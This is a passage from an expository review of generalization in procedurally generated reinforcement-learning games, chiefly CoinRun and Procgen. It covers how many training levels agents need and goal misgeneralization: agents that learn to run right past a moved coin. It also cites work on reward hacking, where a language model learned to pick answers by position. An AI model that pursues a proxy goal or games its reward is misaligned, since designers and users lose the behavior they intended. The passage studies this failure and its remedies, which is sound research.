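An agent should need fewer training levels when the levels are similar, because it has less to learn. McKee and colleagues' generators produce quite similar levels. Every apple-harvesting level has the same 35-by-35 area, with between 1 and 14 patches of apples, and the kitchens in the cooking game are only 4 to 9 cells wide. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 levels were enough for four MiniGrid tasks, while the Procgen games *Ninja* and *Climber* needed more than 10,000. The paper attributes the difference to Procgen's greater variety. The comparison is loose, because the MiniGrid agents were trained with a different method and received the identity of nearby objects instead of an image.

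Variety in appearance can't fully explain how many levels a game needs. RandomMazes has the plainest graphics of Cobbe and colleagues' three games but needed by far the most levels. Its levels vary in layout, which determines where the agent has to go. McKee and colleagues note that levels can also differ in ways that make no difference to the agent, so a count of unique levels is only a rough measure of variety.

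**The need for memory.** The Procgen game *Maze* uses the same algorithm as RandomMazes to build mazes in the same range of sizes, but by default it shows the agent the whole maze. If the upper limit of 10,000 levels holds for *Maze*, hiding most of the maze in RandomMazes may have raised the number of levels needed at least sixfold. The two experiments also used different networks and training settings, which may explain some of the difference. Procgen includes versions of six games that do require memory, but Cobbe and colleagues measured the level counts on the default versions, which need little or none.

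Memory does not always raise the number of levels needed. McKee and colleagues' agents also had an LSTM and a limited view, and the MiniGrid agents saw only 7 by 7 cells, yet both needed only about 1,000 levels. The number may depend on how much an agent gains by remembering a particular level, and in a maze with a hidden goal it gains a lot.

Each count of levels needed applies only to the length of training used. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments can't show whether the amount of experience also matters, because every agent within a game trained for the same number of timesteps. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for teams of agents, nevertheless cites their counts as evidence that the number of levels matters for generalization and the amount of experience doesn't. Keshari found that in the Procgen game *StarPilot*, the gap between scores on training levels and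 new ones was indistinguishable from zero after 8 million timesteps and 2.11 points after 25 million. In *Heist*, agents trained for 25 million timesteps scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54, but did no better than random play on new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and updated the network fewer times, so the effect of training time alone remains unclear.

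The learning method also affects the number. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh and colleagues found that PPO agents trained on few levels of Procgen's *Maze* did worse on new mazes than a random policy. The group of policies they trained avoided this. In *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021), a policy with a built-in planning algorithm learned from expert demonstrations and showed signs of generalizing after only 100 levels in several Procgen games, including *Maze*. Such a policy doesn't have to discover from rewards how to find a path, which is much of what the other agents needed thousands of levels to learn.

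## What the test missed because the coin never moved

The test levels in the CoinRun study came from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin was at the far right in all of them. In principle, an agent that had learned only to run right and stay alive could finish every new level and earn the same reward as one that had learned to fetch the coin. Training on the unbounded set of levels doesn't distinguish these agents either, because the coin is at the far right for all 4.3 billion seeds.

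Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the condition exactly. They compare a true goal $R$, the reward the designer has in mind, with a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$, another reward that calls for much the same behavior in training. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

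where $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that level under goal $R$. Every policy that is best for the proxy goal is then also best for the true goal, so training on the level gives the agent no reason to drop the proxy. If the true goal is to collect the coin and the proxy is to reach the right-hand end, the original CoinRun has only non-distinguishing levels.

### Moving the coin

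In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun in its hard setting for 200 million timesteps, using PPO and IMPALA-CNN without memory. In all of these levels the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents, with no further training, on levels where the coin lay at a random place that the character could reach.

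With so many levels, ordinary overfitting should have been slight, as it was in the interpretability study of CoinRun. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin on the way.

Agents also often touch a moved coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on the same number of levels for the same time and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that switched at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

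Because an agent can hit the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would have hit an invisible one. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this calculation predicts, so the agents may have reacted to it a little. The two studies used different baselines, so their rates can't be compared directly.

Running right is probably easier to learn than fetching the coin. The coin is off screen for most of a level, and the agent must go right to get any reward. When the coin does appear, it is also to the right, so detecting it adds almost nothing to the reward.

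### "Move right" and "reach the wall"

An agent that reached the end of a level could have been heading right or heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the policy had learned to move right. But the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall, which showed that the estimate had come to depend on the wall.

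The coin had no discernible effect on the value estimate. The researchers compared 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and found high values near the end of the level either way. The interpretability team had earlier found that the coin was among the objects that affected their main agent's value estimate, but in their levels the coin was always at the end. When Langosco's group ran that agent on levels with moved coins, it also ran past the coins unless it hit them by accident.

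### How much the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent reached the end without the coin, and larger shares reduced this further. They published the rates only as a chart.

If the coin is moved in 2% of 100,000 training levels, an agent can ignore it in those 2,000 levels and lose very little. Armstrong and colleagues' agent still collected 59% of moved coins by accident, and at that rate the loss in training success is less than one percentage point.

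Arithmetic, cost of ignoring the coin: 0.02 × (100 − 59) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

Surprisingly, this was enough, possibly because the loss is concentrated in a few episodes. When an agent reaches the wall and finds no coin, it gets no reward where the network had predicted a near-certain one, and PPO computes a large error.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a network with memory, a different learning algorithm and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times more than Langosco and colleagues had used. They averaged results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Agents trained with the coin at the end still ran to the end and typically missed a coin in the middle. The agents scored nearly the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they collected almost all of their coins by accident.

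Shah and colleagues then widened the range of coin positions in training. Agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in it.

A little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues altered Procgen's *Maze* so that the cheese, the agent's reward, always lay in the upper right corner. Agents trained on these mazes went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

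Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can keep pursuing a proxy goal when only a few training levels discourage it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can clearly lower the true return, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average return training may stop, with returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy counts as well trained and still pursues the proxy perfectly in the new levels. In the original game, IMPALA-CNN failed on about 2% of levels even with unlimited training levels, so $\varepsilon = 0.02$ is realistic. The theorem would then allow failure with 2% of coins moved, but it doesn't determine which of the allowed policies training will find, and in CoinRun most of the failure disappeared when 2% of coins were moved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar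 result for any training environment that fits two different goals equally well.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them toward something other than what its reward was meant to encourage. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything useful. In their conference slides, they illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images an agent receives.

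"Goal" describes behavior here. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or to want anything, but the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They test this by asking whether a small amount of tuning would be enough for it to succeed. An agent that needed long retraining to learn to reach a coin on a high platform would have a capability failure.

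Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. It compares two explanations for a path $\tau$ that the agent takes through the game:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau|R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau|d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The definition of goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities for each path the policy takes. The first is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards with weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The second is its probability if the policy is a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes, averaged over such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second on average over its paths.

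The researchers tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed policy had produced them. Others wandered at random until they crossed the one route the policy had learned, and the probability for these was 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so the CoinRun result is based on observing the agents' behavior.

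*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low reward" unspecified. This matters in CoinRun because an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in more than half of the levels. A success rate of 59% is only slightly higher than the 55.5% of a script that only moves right, but without that comparison it looks like partial success.

The overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues measured is a loss of competence on new levels. An agent with a misgeneralized goal can finish new levels as reliably as familiar ones, so its generalization gap on their test is close to zero. The two problems depend on different features of the training set:

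| | Coin always at the far right | Coin position varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Few training levels** | The agent recognizes its levels and fails on many new ones. | The agent probably recognizes its levels, including where each coin lies, and fails on many new ones. |
| **Many training levels** | The agent finishes new levels but runs past a coin that lies elsewhere. | The agent finishes new levels and collects the coin wherever it lies. |

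On the CoinRun study's test, an agent trained on many levels scores well whether or not it has learned to look for the coin. Moving the coin separates these agents, but the success rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that dies from one that runs past the coin, since both score zero. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted deaths and stuck characters separately from arrivals at the end without the coin.

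Neither they nor Shah and colleagues trained agents on a few levels with varied coin positions, so that entry in the table is an inference. Results from Procgen's standard *Maze* support it. The cheese there is in a random spot, and Ghosh and colleagues' PPO agents still did badly on new mazes after training on few levels.

### Does the number of levels measure diversity?

These results suggest an objection to counting levels. Agents learned nothing about other coin positions from even 100 million levels with the coin at the far right, but they learned a great deal from 2,000 levels with moved coins. Counting seeds gives equal weight to a level with a new pit and a level with a new coin position. Langosco and colleagues write that Procgen's variety is insufficient and that agents need "diversity of a different sort". The interpretability team's diversity hypothesis is related, since it links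 what a network learns to variety at a particular level of abstraction.

Adding the right variety is hard because, as Shah and colleagues note, training always leaves many features fixed, and designers can't easily foresee which will matter later. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models and cites the CoinRun coin as a close precedent. When the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in training was option A, the model learned to choose by position.

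In their 2018 study, Cobbe and colleagues claimed only that agents trained on enough levels can play other levels from the same generator. The number of training levels is a sound measure for that claim, because the generator stayed the same and only the number of levels changed. The success rates are correct for the levels they tested, but they aren't evidence that the agents had learned to collect coins. Nor would 16,000 levels necessarily contain enough variety in every game.

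The number of levels also affects goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say it requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterward. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels often lacks the skill to reach the end of a new level. With more levels, agents gain that skill, and pursuing the wrong goal becomes the main cause of failure.

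### Remedies

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without showing the agent any rewards in levels with moved coins. Their method, owned by their company Aligned AI, let a trained agent explore 50 such levels and recorded images from its first 50 timesteps in each. It compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person picked the right one from a pair of example images, and the agent trained on that reward for another 100,000 timesteps.

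This agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both candidates at once, without the human choice, collected it in 65.42%. The gain is clear, but the first agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and these results come from the company's own test of a proprietary method.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, which would explain why the agent did not ask sooner when the coin was in an unusual place.

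Some recent work with CoinRun still studies the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new ones. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) reports training 3,000 agents on 20 levels each and testing them on 500 others, to predict from an agent's weights how well it will generalize. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports that a method that limits which parts of the image the policy uses scored higher on new levels in seven of eight Procgen games. The exception was CoinRun, where it scored 8.84 out of 10 and an ordinary convolutional network scored 8.92. The new method's gap was smaller, but only because it also scored lower in training (9.51 against 9.78). Neither paper's results show whether an agent would fetch a coin in an unusual place.

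Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. Their objective is to find the policy whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\left[\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - V^R(\pi;\Lambda)\right]$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels that an adversary picks to make the policy's regret as large as possible. If the policy ignores the reward and goes to a fixed place, the adversary picks levels where the reward lies elsewhere. The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels the generator can make, provided the policy has full information about the level.

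The experiments used grid worlds, such as mazes with cheese, not CoinRun. Agents trained on levels from a fixed distribution pursued the proxy, while existing regret-based methods were more robust, though not in every case. The method also needs a generator that can produce levels where the two goals conflict. The original CoinRun generator can't, so an agent that only runs right well would have no regret on any level it produces, and the adversary couldn't find a level that exposes the proxy.
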